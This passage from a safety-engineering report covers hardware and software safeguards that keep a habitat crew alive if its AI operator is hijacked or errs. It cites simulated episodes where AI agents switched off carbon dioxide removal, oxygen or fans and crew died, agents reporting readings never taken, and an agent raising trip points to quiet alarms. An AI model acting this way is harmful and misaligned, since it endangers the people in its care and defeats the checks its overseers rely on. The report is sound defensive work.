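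The simulated habitat in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* gives similar times. In one episode, the crew could no longer work after both removal units had been off for 28 hours, at which point the calculation above gives a level of about 3.4 kPa. Another crew died within 48 hours of a shutdown, though the agent had also stopped oxygen generation by then. In four Grok 4.7 episodes, the shutdown came about 40 hours before the run ended. Three of those crews lost one member each, and the fourth lost nobody.

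The calculation may slightly underestimate how fast carbon dioxide builds up. Four hours after GPT-6 switched off both removal units, the carbon dioxide reading was equivalent to 1.54 kPa. Even starting from 0.92 kPa, the highest level in any episode without an attack, four hours at the average rate would bring it to only 1.35 kPa. Exercise or uneven mixing could explain the difference.

No one else can come to repair the habitat, so the crew must fix a failure before they become unable to work, which happens well before they would die. In 1976, rescuers found the two cosmonauts of Soyuz 23 alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide. ECSS requires automated safety functions because a failure may leave people unable to reach or operate the equipment that would save them. For the example habitat, 2 kPa of carbon dioxide is a reasonable harmful level to design against. It is below the levels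 at which the evidence suggests people become unable to work, which leaves some margin because the studies tested few people.

Oxygen gives the crew more time, provided the cabin starts with enough. Air picks up water vapour in the airways, at a pressure of 47 mmHg, so the oxygen pressure that reaches the lungs is

$$P_{\text{inspired}} = (P_{\text{cabin}} - 47)\,F$$

where *F* is the oxygen fraction and pressures are in mmHg. NASA reports no sign on Earth that living with an inspired pressure of 127 mmHg degrades health or performance. At 55 kPa, or 413 mmHg, that takes about 35 per cent oxygen. If the generator stopped, the air after two days would be about as thin as at 4,000 metres. Most healthy people could still do useful work, so carbon dioxide sets the earlier deadline. The simulated habitat is less comfortable than this, since its oxygen fraction fell as low as 0.238 without any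 attack, which is already equivalent to about 4,000 metres.

### Failures that leave minutes or seconds

A hole in the hull is much faster. Each square metre of opening into a vacuum passes roughly 200 cubic metres of cabin air a second, so the time for the pressure to fall from *P*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>1</sub> is

$$t = \frac{V}{200\,A}\,\ln\frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

with *V* in cubic metres, *A* in square metres and *t* in seconds. NASA's floor for indefinite exposure is 34.5 kPa. Through a hole 1 cm across, the example habitat would take 45 minutes to fall to that level. A 5 cm hole would take 107 seconds, and an open vent valve of 10 cm would take 27 seconds. If the hatches were shut and the valve opened from a single compartment, that compartment would get there in 5 seconds. Real holes pass somewhat less air than this ideal formula predicts, but not enough to change the picture. The three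 cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 died in 1971 after their capsule lost pressure before re-entry, the only fatal accident above the internationally recognised boundary of space, as O’Callaghan notes in *Aerospace America*.

A patient on a ventilator has even less air in reserve than a person in the habitat, who has 22,500 litres of cabin air. After a normal breath out, an adult's lungs hold about 2.5 litres of gas, including roughly 0.35 litres of oxygen, and the body uses about 0.25 litres of oxygen a minute. If the ventilator stops and the patient cannot breathe, blood oxygen falls dangerously within about a minute. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand can extend this to several minutes in a healthy person, but the time is shorter in a patient with diseased lungs.

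Heat is harder to estimate. ECSS lists 137 watts of body heat per person on the International Space Station. If none of it could escape, a 75 kg person would reach NASA's limit for the onset of mental impairment, 4.7 kJ of stored heat per kilogram, in 43 minutes. Cabin walls and equipment absorb much of the heat, so the real time should be longer, but finding it would take a thermal model or a test.

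| Failure | Time to effect | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm vent valve opens to space | 27 seconds to 34.5 kPa | Valve closed |
| Ventilator stops | About 1 minute on ordinary air | None without another means of breathing |
| 5 cm hole in the hull | 107 seconds to 34.5 kPa | Compartment sealed, with nobody in it |
| Cooling stops | At least 43 minutes | Other heat sources off, life support on |
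| Fans stop with all four crew in one compartment | 3 hours to 2 kPa of carbon dioxide | Fans running, unless there is smoke |
| Carbon dioxide removal stops | 15 hours to 2 kPa | Another removal unit running |
| Oxygen generation stops | 2 days to the equivalent of 4,000 metres | Stored oxygen in use |

Designers should calculate these times without assuming any help from emergency masks or fire extinguishers. NASA does not let designers count emergency equipment towards the number of failures a spacecraft can tolerate, because such equipment cannot reliably prevent the event that makes it necessary.

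The table also shows how little supervision an AI operator can provide by itself. Habdank's agents worked in shifts four hours apart, and that gap is longer than any of the first five times in the table, except possibly the one for cooling. An agent that checks the plant continuously would do better.

### Deriving a trip point

A trip has to act early enough for its action to take effect before the harmful level. If *H* is the harmful level, *r* the fastest credible rate of rise, *t*<sub>d</sub> the time to detect the problem, *t*<sub>r</sub> the time for the response to take effect and *e* the largest sensor error, then the highest acceptable trip point *L* is

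$$L = H - r\,(t_d + t_r) - e$$

For carbon dioxide in the example habitat, *H* is 2 kPa and *r* is 0.42 kPa an hour, the rate while two people exercise. The detection time includes the time the gas takes to reach the sensor. ECSS lists an airflow of about 66 litres a second within station modules, which would replace the air in an 18,000-litre compartment in four and a half minutes, so fifteen minutes for mixing and sensing is plausible. Allowing another fifteen minutes for the second removal unit to start and take effect brings the total to half an hour. With a sensor error of 0.1 kPa, the trip point is 2 − 0.42 × 0.5 − 0.1, or about 1.7 kPa.

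That leaves no time to respond if the second unit fails to start. The crew may have to wake up, find the fault and repair it. Allowing eight hours for this at the average rate lowers the trip point to 1 kPa. The relay described at the start of the report, which starts the second unit at 0.8 kPa, would leave about ten hours. Even with that much time, repair by the crew is a weak last defence, because HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred where the designers have taken exceptional care.

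NASA's 0.4 kPa limit is too low to use for *H*. It would put the trip point at 0.09 kPa, below the setpoint of 0.3 kPa, so the second unit would run all the time. The limit is a target for the controller in normal running, while the trip protects against a much more serious level.

The sensor also has to read the level in question. According to ECSS, the American requirement for the space station was to monitor carbon dioxide from 0 to 2.0 kPa. That range is enough for a trip at 0.8 kPa, but above 2.0 kPa the reading would stay at the top of the scale, and a person or an AI operator could mistake that for a steady level.

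For a hull breach, the same reasoning can show that no trip will work. Suppose sensing the leak and closing a hatch take 25 seconds in total and the pressure sensor can be wrong by 0.5 kPa. The system then has to trip at 39 kPa for a 5 cm hole, well below the normal 55 kPa, and at 53.9 kPa for a 10 cm valve. On the space station, the permitted band of normal pressure is nearly 5 kPa wide, so a trip just 1.1 kPa below normal would act constantly. ECSS requires designers to detect a leak by its rate as well as by a pressure threshold. This helps with detection, but closing the hatch still takes time, so the designer has to prevent the valve from opening.

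### False trips and sensor voting

A lower trip point gives the crew more time but causes more false trips. The 0.8 kPa relay would trip falsely in the simulated habitat, where carbon dioxide reached 0.92 kPa without any attack. The habitat's designer would have to improve the removal system or accept a trip point of about 1 kPa.

Random sensor noise adds to the problem. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.05 kPa and the trip point is 0.8 kPa. At a true level of 0.4 kPa, a false reading above the trip point would be eight standard deviations out and would practically never happen. At 0.7 kPa, it would be only two standard deviations out, so a sensor taking an independent reading every minute would produce about 33 false readings a day.

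The harm from a false trip depends on what the trip sets off. Starting a spare removal unit wastes some power and wears the unit. Closing a hatch stops air from moving between compartments and can separate the crew. Frequent false trips of either kind give people a reason to disable the device. NASA's *10.0 Crew Interfaces* lets crews inhibit alerts that a faulty sensor keeps setting off, but warns that crews who forget to re-enable an alert may miss a hazard. It therefore requires the system to report inhibited alerts periodically.

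Engineers reduce false trips by combining sensors. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the trip acts when any two of three sensors exceed the limit. If each sensor independently gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, the probability that at least two are wrong is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The table compares this with simpler arrangements, assuming each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of reading falsely high and a 1 per cent chance of missing a real rise.

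| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing a real rise |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

This logic doesn't need software. Each sensor operates a relay with two contacts. The designer wires the contacts in series pairs, one pair for each combination of two sensors, and connects the three pairs in parallel. Current flows when both contacts in any pair close. While one sensor is being repaired, the other two have to work as one of the two-sensor arrangements, and the designer should choose which one in advance. For carbon dioxide removal, it is usually better to let either sensor start the system, because an unnecessary start does much less harm than a missed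 one.

Voting can't make up for a trip point that is too close to the normal level. In the noisy case above, two-out-of-three voting would cut 33 false readings a day to about two false trips, which is still too many. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one technician calibrates all three with the same faulty gas bottle, all three will be wrong in the same way.

### Harm that never crosses a limit

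Suppose the AI operator has to save energy and keep carbon dioxide below the 0.8 kPa trip point. Removing the gas takes power, so the operator uses the least energy by holding the level just below the trip point, say at 0.7 kPa. The trip never activates, except by mistake, and the crew live indefinitely with carbon dioxide at nearly twice NASA's limit.

People living at 0.7 kPa (5.3 mmHg) of carbon dioxide would be in a range where astronauts have reported fatigue, nausea and poor sleep. *Carbon Dioxide Threat in Space* (Evans, 2025) cites a finding that each additional 1 mmHg doubles the risk of headache, and a recommendation to keep the seven-day average below 2.5 mmHg. At that rate, going from 2.5 to 5.3 mmHg would raise the risk about sevenfold. The effect on judgement is less clear. NASA cites three studies, including one of submariners, that found no clear loss of cognitive performance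 at the levels on spacecraft and submarines. At least two tested only short exposures, so they are weak evidence about the effects of months at 0.7 kPa.

A second limit based on duration would help. A contact that closes at 0.5 kPa could run a timer that starts the second removal unit after the level has been high for a total of 24 hours in a week. The timer should not reset when the level drops below 0.5, or one short dip a day would keep it from ever reaching 24 hours. HSE also advises that trips should not reset themselves without good justification. If the 0.8 kPa trip did, the second unit would switch off as soon as the level fell below 0.8, and the carbon dioxide could go up and down around that point for weeks.

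Commands that are acceptable separately can also be harmful in combination. A total pressure just above 34.5 kPa is within NASA's range, and 21 per cent oxygen is normal at sea level. Together they give an inspired oxygen pressure of about 44 mmHg, close to what climbers breathe on the summit of Everest without bottled oxygen. Separate limits on pressure and oxygen percentage would allow this combination, but a trip on the partial pressure of oxygen would catch it.

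Maintenance can make two permitted actions dangerous together. Suppose each removal unit can handle four people at full power. The AI operator is allowed to take one unit out of service for repair and to run the other at half power overnight. If it does both, carbon dioxide rises by 0.05 kPa an hour and goes from 0.4 to 0.8 kPa in about seven and a half hours. The relay then signals the idle unit to start, but that unit can't run because it has been taken apart for repair.

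Finally, all the calculations so far treat the cabin as one well-mixed volume, but carbon dioxide can collect in pockets. Janet Kavandi told O'Callaghan that on her first flight, in 1998, an astronaut floated into a corner to fetch a bag and became lightheaded and nauseated because carbon dioxide had built up there. The astronaut recovered after moving away. NASA also notes that fixed sensors can miss local changes in carbon dioxide.

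If the four crew members sleep in one compartment supplied with 66 litres of fresh air a second, the carbon dioxide there stays only about 0.03 kPa above the level in the incoming air. If the fans stop, the carbon dioxide they exhale builds up in the compartment's 18 cubic metres of air, rising by 0.34 kPa an hour. After eight hours it could be above 3 kPa, with no increase at a sensor in the next compartment. The Grok 4.6 agent caused this kind of build-up when it switched off the ventilation.

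Voting can make this worse if the designer puts three sensors in three different compartments and requires two to agree, because the two in good air will outvote the one where people are sleeping. The three sensors in a voting group have to measure the same air, so full two-out-of-three protection in all five compartments would take 15 sensors. A cheaper option is to put one sensor in each compartment and let any of them start the fans and the second removal unit, but this causes more false starts.

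### Mistakes in the specification

Most of the errors described above happen before anyone installs a relay, when someone decides what the device should measure and at what level it should act. Some old evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide to why control systems fail, includes an analysis of 34 incidents that dates from its first edition in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the main causes of those incidents.

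| Primary cause | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 per cent represents only about 15 incidents, and HSE chose its case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The figures therefore do not estimate how often modern systems fail for each reason, and they predate AI operators. HSE maintained in 2003 that the lessons still applied. The second-largest share is also relevant to a habitat whose AI operator may receive several software updates during a mission.

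It is easy to get a specification wrong by using the wrong units. NASA's requirements for commercial space stations limit carbon dioxide to 3,950 parts per million, according to O'Callaghan. That equals 3 mmHg at sea-level pressure, but only 1.6 mmHg at the example habitat's pressure of 55 kPa, where 3 mmHg is about 7,300 parts per million. An engineer who copied NASA's figure into the habitat's specification would make the hardware enforce a limit nearly twice as strict as NASA intended.

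A device can also measure the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the process safety book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm never sounded. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available. A habitat interlock that checked only whether the removal units had power would have the same flaw.

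## Blocking dangerous commands with hardware

An open 10 cm vent valve would lower the example habitat's pressure too fast for any trip to help, so the hardware has to keep the valve shut whatever the AI operator commands. The hardware must also block other must-not-work functions, such as releasing fire-extinguishing gas into a compartment where people are asleep. Spacecraft designers have some of the most explicit rules for this, and they count the physical breaks between a command and its effect to make sure there are several.

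### Why a backup does not help

Engineers protect a must-work function, such as carbon dioxide removal, by adding spare units that can take over if one stops. For a must-not-work function, such as venting air, spares make accidental operation more likely. A second vent valve beside the first would make unwanted venting about twice as likely, because the air would have a second way out. The barriers have to be in series, so that air escapes only if all of them open.

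In a 2023 bulletin, NASA explained why flight termination systems, the explosive charges that destroy a rocket if it goes off course, need more protection against accidental firing when a crew is on board. Commercial systems for uncrewed rockets have duplicate circuits to make sure that the charges fire on command. On a crewed rocket, an accidental firing by either circuit would prevent the crew from escaping. NASA therefore requires enough inhibits in each circuit to prevent accidental firing even after two faults. The commercial systems' protection against accidental firing was designed for the ground crew. Their arming switch could be in the ground equipment, for example, where it would not protect people in flight. Anyone buying industrial equipment for a habitat should likewise check whom its safeguards were designed to protect.

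### How the space station counts inhibits

Under NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019), no combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each may kill or disable a person. Designers must therefore provide three verifiable controls for a hazard that could kill or disable someone, and two for a hazard that could cause only a non-disabling injury.

When the danger comes from energy reaching a device, the controls are usually inhibits, such as a relay between a battery and an explosive charge or a valve between a fuel tank and a thruster. NASA's definition also covers software features that prevent an event. An AI operator that can change the software can remove these features, so the habitat's designer should count only physical breaks as inhibits.

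Three inhibits count as three only if they are independent, meaning that no single credible failure, event or environment removes more than one. If one timer closes three relays, NASA counts them as a single inhibit, because a fault in the timer would close them all. A computer that can close all three poses the same problem.

For computers, the station has separate rules, NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (1995), known as SSP 50038. NASA's *Preparing and Evaluating Commercial Services Contracts* cites a later revision, which covers fault tolerance and memory corruption among other things. The 2019 document explains when the rules apply:

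- If there is no computer, or the computer controls no hazard, SSP 50038 does not apply.
- If a computer controls one inhibit, and switches or other non-computer devices control the rest, the general requirements apply. NASA counts a failure of that computer as one failure.
- If software controls more than one inhibit, the designer must also meet stricter requirements or use failure-tolerant computers. For a must-not-work function, the stricter options are to separate the control paths, contain faults, or make the computer fail safe, which typically means that the equipment stops working after the first failure.

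The middle case suits an AI operator well because even the operator's worst command removes only one inhibit, but only if it cannot reach the other two by another route.

NASA also forbids any single command that creates a hazard, or that weakens the protection against a hazard while it exists. A chain of commands sent together from the ground may remove no more than one inhibit. The list of hazardous commands includes switching on a dangerous system that is normally unpowered. This matters because a computer that controls every inhibit can be exempt from SSP 50038 while it has no power. In the habitat, the designer would have to check that the AI operator could not turn that computer on by closing its breaker.

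NASA's *Key Considerations When Developing Avionics for Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) calls for designers to write down which failures their system tolerates. Its examples of failures include a component that acts without the necessary preconditions and one that sends data in the wrong order. For the AI operator, designers could write "any command, in any order, at any time".

### Wiring the breaks, and knowing that they are there

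The position of the breaks also matters. A direct current flows out through a positive lead and back through a return lead. If all three relays are in the positive lead, a loose wire or stray washer could connect the supply to the far side of the last relay and bypass all three. NASA therefore requires two breaks in the positive lead and one in the return lead, so that current that bypasses the first two still has no way back. It added the return-lead rule after the Challenger accident in 1986 because it had concluded that a fault could credibly bypass every break on the supply side. A test has to show that each inhibit can remove the power by itself.

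An inhibit can also fail without anyone noticing. If a relay's contacts weld shut while the other relays are open, the system looks as safe as before. In NASA's example of a circuit with two inhibits, the first failure goes unnoticed and the second fires the charges. The station's rules therefore require monitoring of two of the three inhibits if a crew member, the ground or a computer can remove them. A badly designed monitor can pass enough current to defeat the inhibit it monitors.

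### A vent valve for the example habitat

Suppose each compartment of the habitat has a vent valve, so that the crew can put out a fire by venting the air into space after everyone has left. An electric motor opens the valve, and a spring closes it when the current stops. A second valve in the same pipe has no motor. A crew member in the next compartment turns it by hand, using a shaft through the wall.

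| Barrier | Where it is | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Positive lead | A command from the AI operator |
| Hatch contacts | Positive lead | The crew latch all of the compartment's hatches |
| Key switch | Return lead | A crew member in the next compartment holds the key turned |
| Hand valve | Vent pipe | A crew member in the next compartment turns the shaft |

If the AI operator commands the valve to open, the relay closes but no current flows. If a stray wire has also bridged the hatch contacts, the open key switch still stops the current. The design therefore withstands two failures, as NASA's rule requires.

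The hand valve protects against the motor-driven valve sticking open. All three electrical breaks act on that one valve, and if grit holds it open after a test, air escapes even with no current. NASA accepts some single mechanisms without a backup if they are simple, strong and thoroughly tested, an approach it calls "design for minimum risk". In a habitat whose crew cannot leave, a second valve in series is a small addition worth making to avoid relying on a single mechanism.

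The hatch contacts are independent of the AI operator only if people work the hatches. If the hatches have motors that the AI can command, it could latch the hatches and then close its own relay, which removes two of the three electrical breaks. It could also trap someone inside.

The key switch and the hand valve are not fully independent, because both depend on a person. One convincing false report of a fire could lead the crew to operate both. Under NASA's definition, that report is a single event that removes two barriers. The crew need a way to check the report without going through the agent. A smoke detector wired directly to a lamp beside the key switch would help, and so would a window. NASA already requires the station's hatches to allow a visual inspection of the space beyond. Even if the crew were deceived, the hatch contacts would limit the loss to one sealed compartment, and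 the window would give them a chance to see anyone inside.

The lamps that show each relay's state also need their own wires. Habdank's agents sometimes reported readings they had never taken, and an agent that is the only source of the inhibits' status could report a welded relay as open.

In a real fire, the crew might need a minute to latch the hatches, look through the window, open the hand valve and turn the key. That delay seems acceptable, since an unwanted opening would take a compartment to 34.5 kPa in about five seconds. But if smoke has incapacitated all four crew members, nobody can vent the compartment. The designer has to decide whether that danger is more serious than an unwanted opening. I would not give the agent the means to open the valve alone to cover that case.

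### Springs, chains and narrow pipes

A mechanical part can stop or limit some dangerous functions without relays. NASA ranks automatic devices such as relief valves and thermostats second, after designing out the hazard and ahead of alarms and procedures.

The direction a hatch opens can be enough to block a dangerous command. With air at 55 kPa on one side and a vacuum on the other, the air pushes on a hatch of half a square metre with 27,500 newtons, about the weight of 2.8 tonnes. If the hatch opens towards the air, nobody can pull it open against that force. NASA requires that the station's hatches be impossible to open until the pressures on both sides are equal.

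A relief valve works in the opposite direction, letting air out when the pressure is too high. With the spring described at the start of the report, it opens at 60 kPa. An AI operator that kept feeding gas into the cabin could waste stored gas through this valve, but it could not use the valve to empty the habitat, because the spring closes it as the pressure falls. If the valve stuck fully open, cabin pressure would fall from 60 to 34.5 kPa in about eight minutes, so the crew need a cap within reach.

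A narrow pipe can slow the effect of a dangerous command. Suppose a restrictor in the line from an oxygen tank passes at most 8 kg a day. The crew use 3.28 kg a day, so with the control valve fully open, the oxygen pressure rises by about 4 kPa a day. Starting from 35 per cent oxygen, the cabin pressure would take 30 hours to reach 60 kPa, and the air would then be about 40 per cent oxygen. The fire risk would be greater, but the crew would have had more than a day to notice the change. However, the restrictor also limits how fast they can replace air after a leak.

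Anaesthesia machines mix oxygen with nitrous oxide, and a mixture with too little oxygen can suffocate the patient. A mechanical link helps prevent this. On one common design, a chain connects the two control knobs. Turning up the nitrous oxide far enough also turns up the oxygen, which keeps oxygen at about a quarter of the mixture or more. The chain controls only flow, so if someone has connected the wrong gas to the oxygen inlet, the machine delivers that gas instead of oxygen. Machines therefore also need an oxygen analyser on the patient's side.

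Ventilators have a relief valve that limits the pressure in the patient's airway if the control system drives it too high. Clinicians usually try to keep the pressure in the lungs below about 30 cm of water, but the valve may open only at two or three times that, because some patients briefly need high pressures. The valve can prevent a burst lung, but a controller could still slowly damage the lungs at pressures too low to open it.

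A submarine running its diesel engines just below the surface draws air through a mast called a snorkel. When a wave covers the mast, a valve shuts to keep water out, and the engines draw air from inside the hull instead. A one-megawatt diesel takes in roughly 1.4 cubic metres a second, so in a hull with 1,000 cubic metres of air, the pressure would fall by a tenth in about 75 seconds. A vacuum switch therefore stops the engines when the hull pressure drops too far. In 2003, all 70 people on the Chinese submarine 361 died. Many outside analysts think its diesels used up the air after the intake closed, but China has not published a full technical account.

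The submarine's cut-out can be simple because the boat has batteries, so stopping a diesel is safe. The cut-out would be much harder to design if the engine also supplied the crew's oxygen.

### Separate sensors, logic and valves in process plants

Many dangers in chemical plants do not produce a force that can move a spring. The main standard for protecting these plants with instruments is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. These systems consist of sensors, a logic unit that determines when to act, and final elements such as shut-off valves. The logic unit can be a relay circuit or a safety computer. Safety instrumented systems are separate from the ordinary control system that runs the plant.

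The habitat's oxygen tank shows why the protective system should have its own valve. The controller adjusts a control valve using one oxygen sensor. If that valve sticks open, too much oxygen flows in, and a protective system that used the same valve could not stop it. A second valve upstream, with its own sensor and relay, can still shut off the flow. The relay keeps this valve open against a spring. At an oxygen pressure of 23 kPa, the relay cuts the current and the spring shuts the valve. A broken wire would also shut it, which is acceptable here because the crew can live for about two days on the oxygen already in the cabin.

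IEC 61511 lets designers share some equipment between control and safety systems if they show that the safety function remains good enough. Suppliers now sell control and safety systems that share networks and engineering tools. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) warns that this integration may affect the separation on which safety depends, and gives buyers guidance on judging such products. *RIL-1101* says that nuclear plants apply stricter separation in their safety systems, using components that are electrically isolated and physically apart.

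In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) applies the principle to AI. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, expects plants to give AI more authority over time, but his condition is that the same system should never both optimise and protect the process. The AI may adjust the process, but it should have no means of changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing a safeguard.

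### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients either with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by aiming a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the parts for each mode into position. Firing the strong beam without the target in place was a must-not-work function. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

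Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry. The screen showed the correction, but another part of the program had already begun setting up the machine and missed it. In a later accident in Yakima, Washington, the program skipped its check of the turntable because a counter had rolled over to zero, as it did on every 256th pass.

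The Therac-20's software had the same editing error. A physicist in Chicago found that the error blew fuses and tripped breakers on that machine, but the hardware prevented an overdose. The interlocks had hidden the fault for years and given the software a better record than it would have had without them. The AI at Yokkaichi also has a good record, but the plant kept its interlocks, so the record does not show that the AI would be safe without them.

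AECL suspected that a faulty switch caused an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, but could not reproduce the failure. The death toll is uncertain because some of the patients were already seriously ill with cancer, but most accounts count at least three deaths from the overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, warn against blaming a single error and also criticise AECL's confidence in its software and its poor response to early reports. The eventual repairs included new hardware protection as well as corrected code.

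### Triton: an attack on the safety computer

The Saudi petrochemical plant in the Triton case had a separate safety system, which ran on Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. In 2017, intruders moved through the plant's networks to a workstation that engineers used to program those controllers, and installed their own code from there. The controllers have a physical key that determines whether they accept new programs, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming.

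The plant shut down in June and again in August, and investigators found the intrusion after the second shutdown. Nobody was hurt. The attackers probably caused the shutdowns by mistake, when their code made the controllers detect a fault and go to their safe state. What they meant to do next is disputed. Investigators at the security company FireEye thought the attackers were preparing to cause physical damage, but the attack ended before anyone could know. US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute, but no court has tried the case.

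The Triton attack is evidence that putting safety functions on a separate computer does not isolate them enough. The safety computers had their own processors, but the tool that could reprogram them was reachable over a network. Their self-checks did expose the attack, but a habitat would not benefit in the same way from a safety computer that responds to a fault by shutting everything down.

### Nerpa: gas in occupied compartments

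On 8 November 2008, during sea trials of the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa, the fire-suppression system released its gas into occupied compartments when there was no fire. Twenty people died, most of them civilian specialists, and dozens more needed treatment.

Investigators said a sailor, Dmitry Grobov, had started the system from a control panel without permission. He confessed, then withdrew the confession. The defence argued that the control system was faulty and could have released the gas on its own. A jury acquitted Grobov and the captain in 2011, and a second jury did the same after a higher court ordered a retrial. The gas is also disputed. Tests reportedly found that a supplier had mixed the specified agent with a cheaper, more toxic solvent, which may have made the release deadlier.

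Whoever or whatever gave the command, the release did not require a separate physical action at the compartment to confirm that it was empty. Many carbon dioxide fire systems on land have a valve that maintenance workers lock shut before they enter the protected room. They may also have a siren and a delay that run on gas pressure, so that people get a warning even if the electronics have failed. In the habitat, each compartment could have a key for every person inside, with the gas valve locked shut until all the keys are back in a panel by the hatch. People who live in those compartments would find this tiresome and might stop using the keys. A hand valve outside the hatch, beside a window, is less elegant but more likely to remain in use.

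### The case for software guards and safety computers

A software guard is a program that checks the controller's commands and rejects dangerous ones. It can run on an ordinary computer or a certified safety computer, and can do several things the devices above cannot.

The main advantage of a software guard is that it can take account of circumstances. Before it accepts a command to stop the fans, it can compare smoke readings, airflow and carbon dioxide in all five compartments. A relay circuit can handle two or three such conditions, but with twenty it becomes large and hard to check. A software guard can also adjust its limits. If the crew planned to live at 45 kPa for a week, it could lower its low-pressure limit for that week, while a fixed trip at 50 kPa would stay triggered all week.

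NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* is a good guide to what such a guard should do. The software must reject commands that arrive in a dangerous order, check that the necessary conditions hold before carrying out a critical command, and detect unintended changes to its own memory. No single software event may start a hazard. NASA's *Software Safety-Critical Requirements* adds that a reading from one sensor should not be enough to trigger a critical sequence, and that software must not undermine the independence of the inhibits.

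Safety computers also find many of their own faults. A relay with welded contacts may go unnoticed until someone tests it, whereas a safety computer can check its outputs continually and raise an alarm. I&C's *Today’s advanced safety system is but the beginning* (2026) says that hardwired trips in the 1980s had single points of failure, long tests and limited diagnostics. Operators either accepted more risk or added redundancy and lost running time. The writer, a sales executive at Schneider Electric, has a product to promote, but the criticism of old relay systems is fair. NEI (2021), the US nuclear industry's trade association, also expects digital equipment to improve reliability and safety.

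The main objection to software guards is that nobody can test complex software completely. IET's *Computer Based Safety Critical Systems* points out that software does not wear out, and that its failures come from errors present from the start or from incorrect data. Someone can test all 32 combinations of a five-contact circuit in an afternoon. A guard that reads ten sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 10<sup>36</sup> input combinations, even before considering their order. A second computer running the same program does not help if both contain the same error. NEI acknowledges this danger and lists methods that the US regulator has accepted for ruling it out, including installing different kinds of equipment and, for simple devices only, extensive testing.

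Some software rules also assume a human operator. NASA requires two independent actions to override a software function, such as a touchscreen entry followed by a physical button press, which guards against accidental input. If both actions are network messages, an AI operator can send the second as easily as the first, so at least one must be a physical action that the AI cannot perform.

### Matching the guard to the danger

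The choice depends on how quickly a command can kill and on how much information is needed to judge it.

| Danger | Suitable guard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vent valve opens | Inhibits in series, some worked by hand | Harm within seconds, and the crew rarely need the function |
| Cabin pressure too high | Spring relief valve | The pressure itself moves the valve |
| Too much oxygen | Flow restrictor and a separate shut-off valve | The restrictor gives the crew time |
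| Fire gas enters an occupied compartment | Hand valve outside the hatch | A person can look inside first |
| Fans stop when there is no smoke | Small relay circuit or safety computer | The right action depends on a few conditions |
| Several settings drift towards danger | Software guard on a separate computer | It takes many readings over time to notice |

The last row shows a gap in physical protection. Koelemij describes how a manipulated AI could make small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's safety margin. Springs and relays can't detect this. A software guard might, so the habitat should have software guards too, even though hardware is harder to hack.

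With a conventional controller, a designer could reasonably protect more of these functions with a safety computer on the plant network, because a PID loop can't search the network for that computer. An AI operator with network access can read the safety computer's manual, find its programming port and write code for it. It could do this without a hostile goal. An agent told to stop nuisance alarms, for example, might find that raising a trip point is the quickest solution. Unlike the Triton intruders, who first had to get into the plant, the agent already has access and valid credentials.

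NASA requires encryption, sender authentication and protection against replayed commands for space station equipment that receives hazardous commands over the station's local network. These measures keep outsiders from issuing commands, but an AI operator is an authorised sender, so its harmful commands would pass every check. Two other NASA rules are more useful here. Hazardous command paths must be isolated from networks that do not meet the requirements, and a flood of network traffic must not weaken any control over a hazard.

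The habitat's safety computer should take its readings from its own wired sensors and have no network connection through which anyone could change its program. Its programming key switch should be set to run, and the key kept in a locked box. The computer can still send diagnostics to the crew and the agent through a one-way link, such as an optical transmitter with no receiver at the computer's end. This design rules out the remote repairs and updates that make modern safety systems attractive. To correct an error, a crew member would have to take a laptop to the cabinet, and the agent must not have access to that laptop.

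## Keeping air, pressure and breathing support running without the controller

Open relays and locked programming ports can stop an AI operator from venting the cabin, but they don't keep the air breathable. If the AI operator sets both carbon dioxide removal units to zero power, something must still remove the gas. A designer can wire part of the equipment so that no command can turn it below a minimum, add a simple controller that takes over from the AI operator, or store supplies that work without power or software. The example habitat needs all three, because they fail in different circumstances.

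### A minimum that no command can lower

*Environmental Control and Life Support System* (Sadowski, 2006), a Space Shuttle training manual, describes an emergency regulator that let gas into the cabin whenever the pressure fell below 8 psi (55 kPa). Unlike the ordinary regulators, it had no inlet valve that the crew could close, so it was always ready to supply at least 34 kg of gas an hour. Valves further upstream could still cut off its gas, however, and in the normal launch configuration no gas could reach the emergency regulator on one of the Shuttle's two pressure systems.

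To supply oxygen, the Shuttle crew plugged a small orifice into a cabin outlet. It was sized for the number of people on board, so oxygen flowed in at about the rate they used it, without a sensor or controller.

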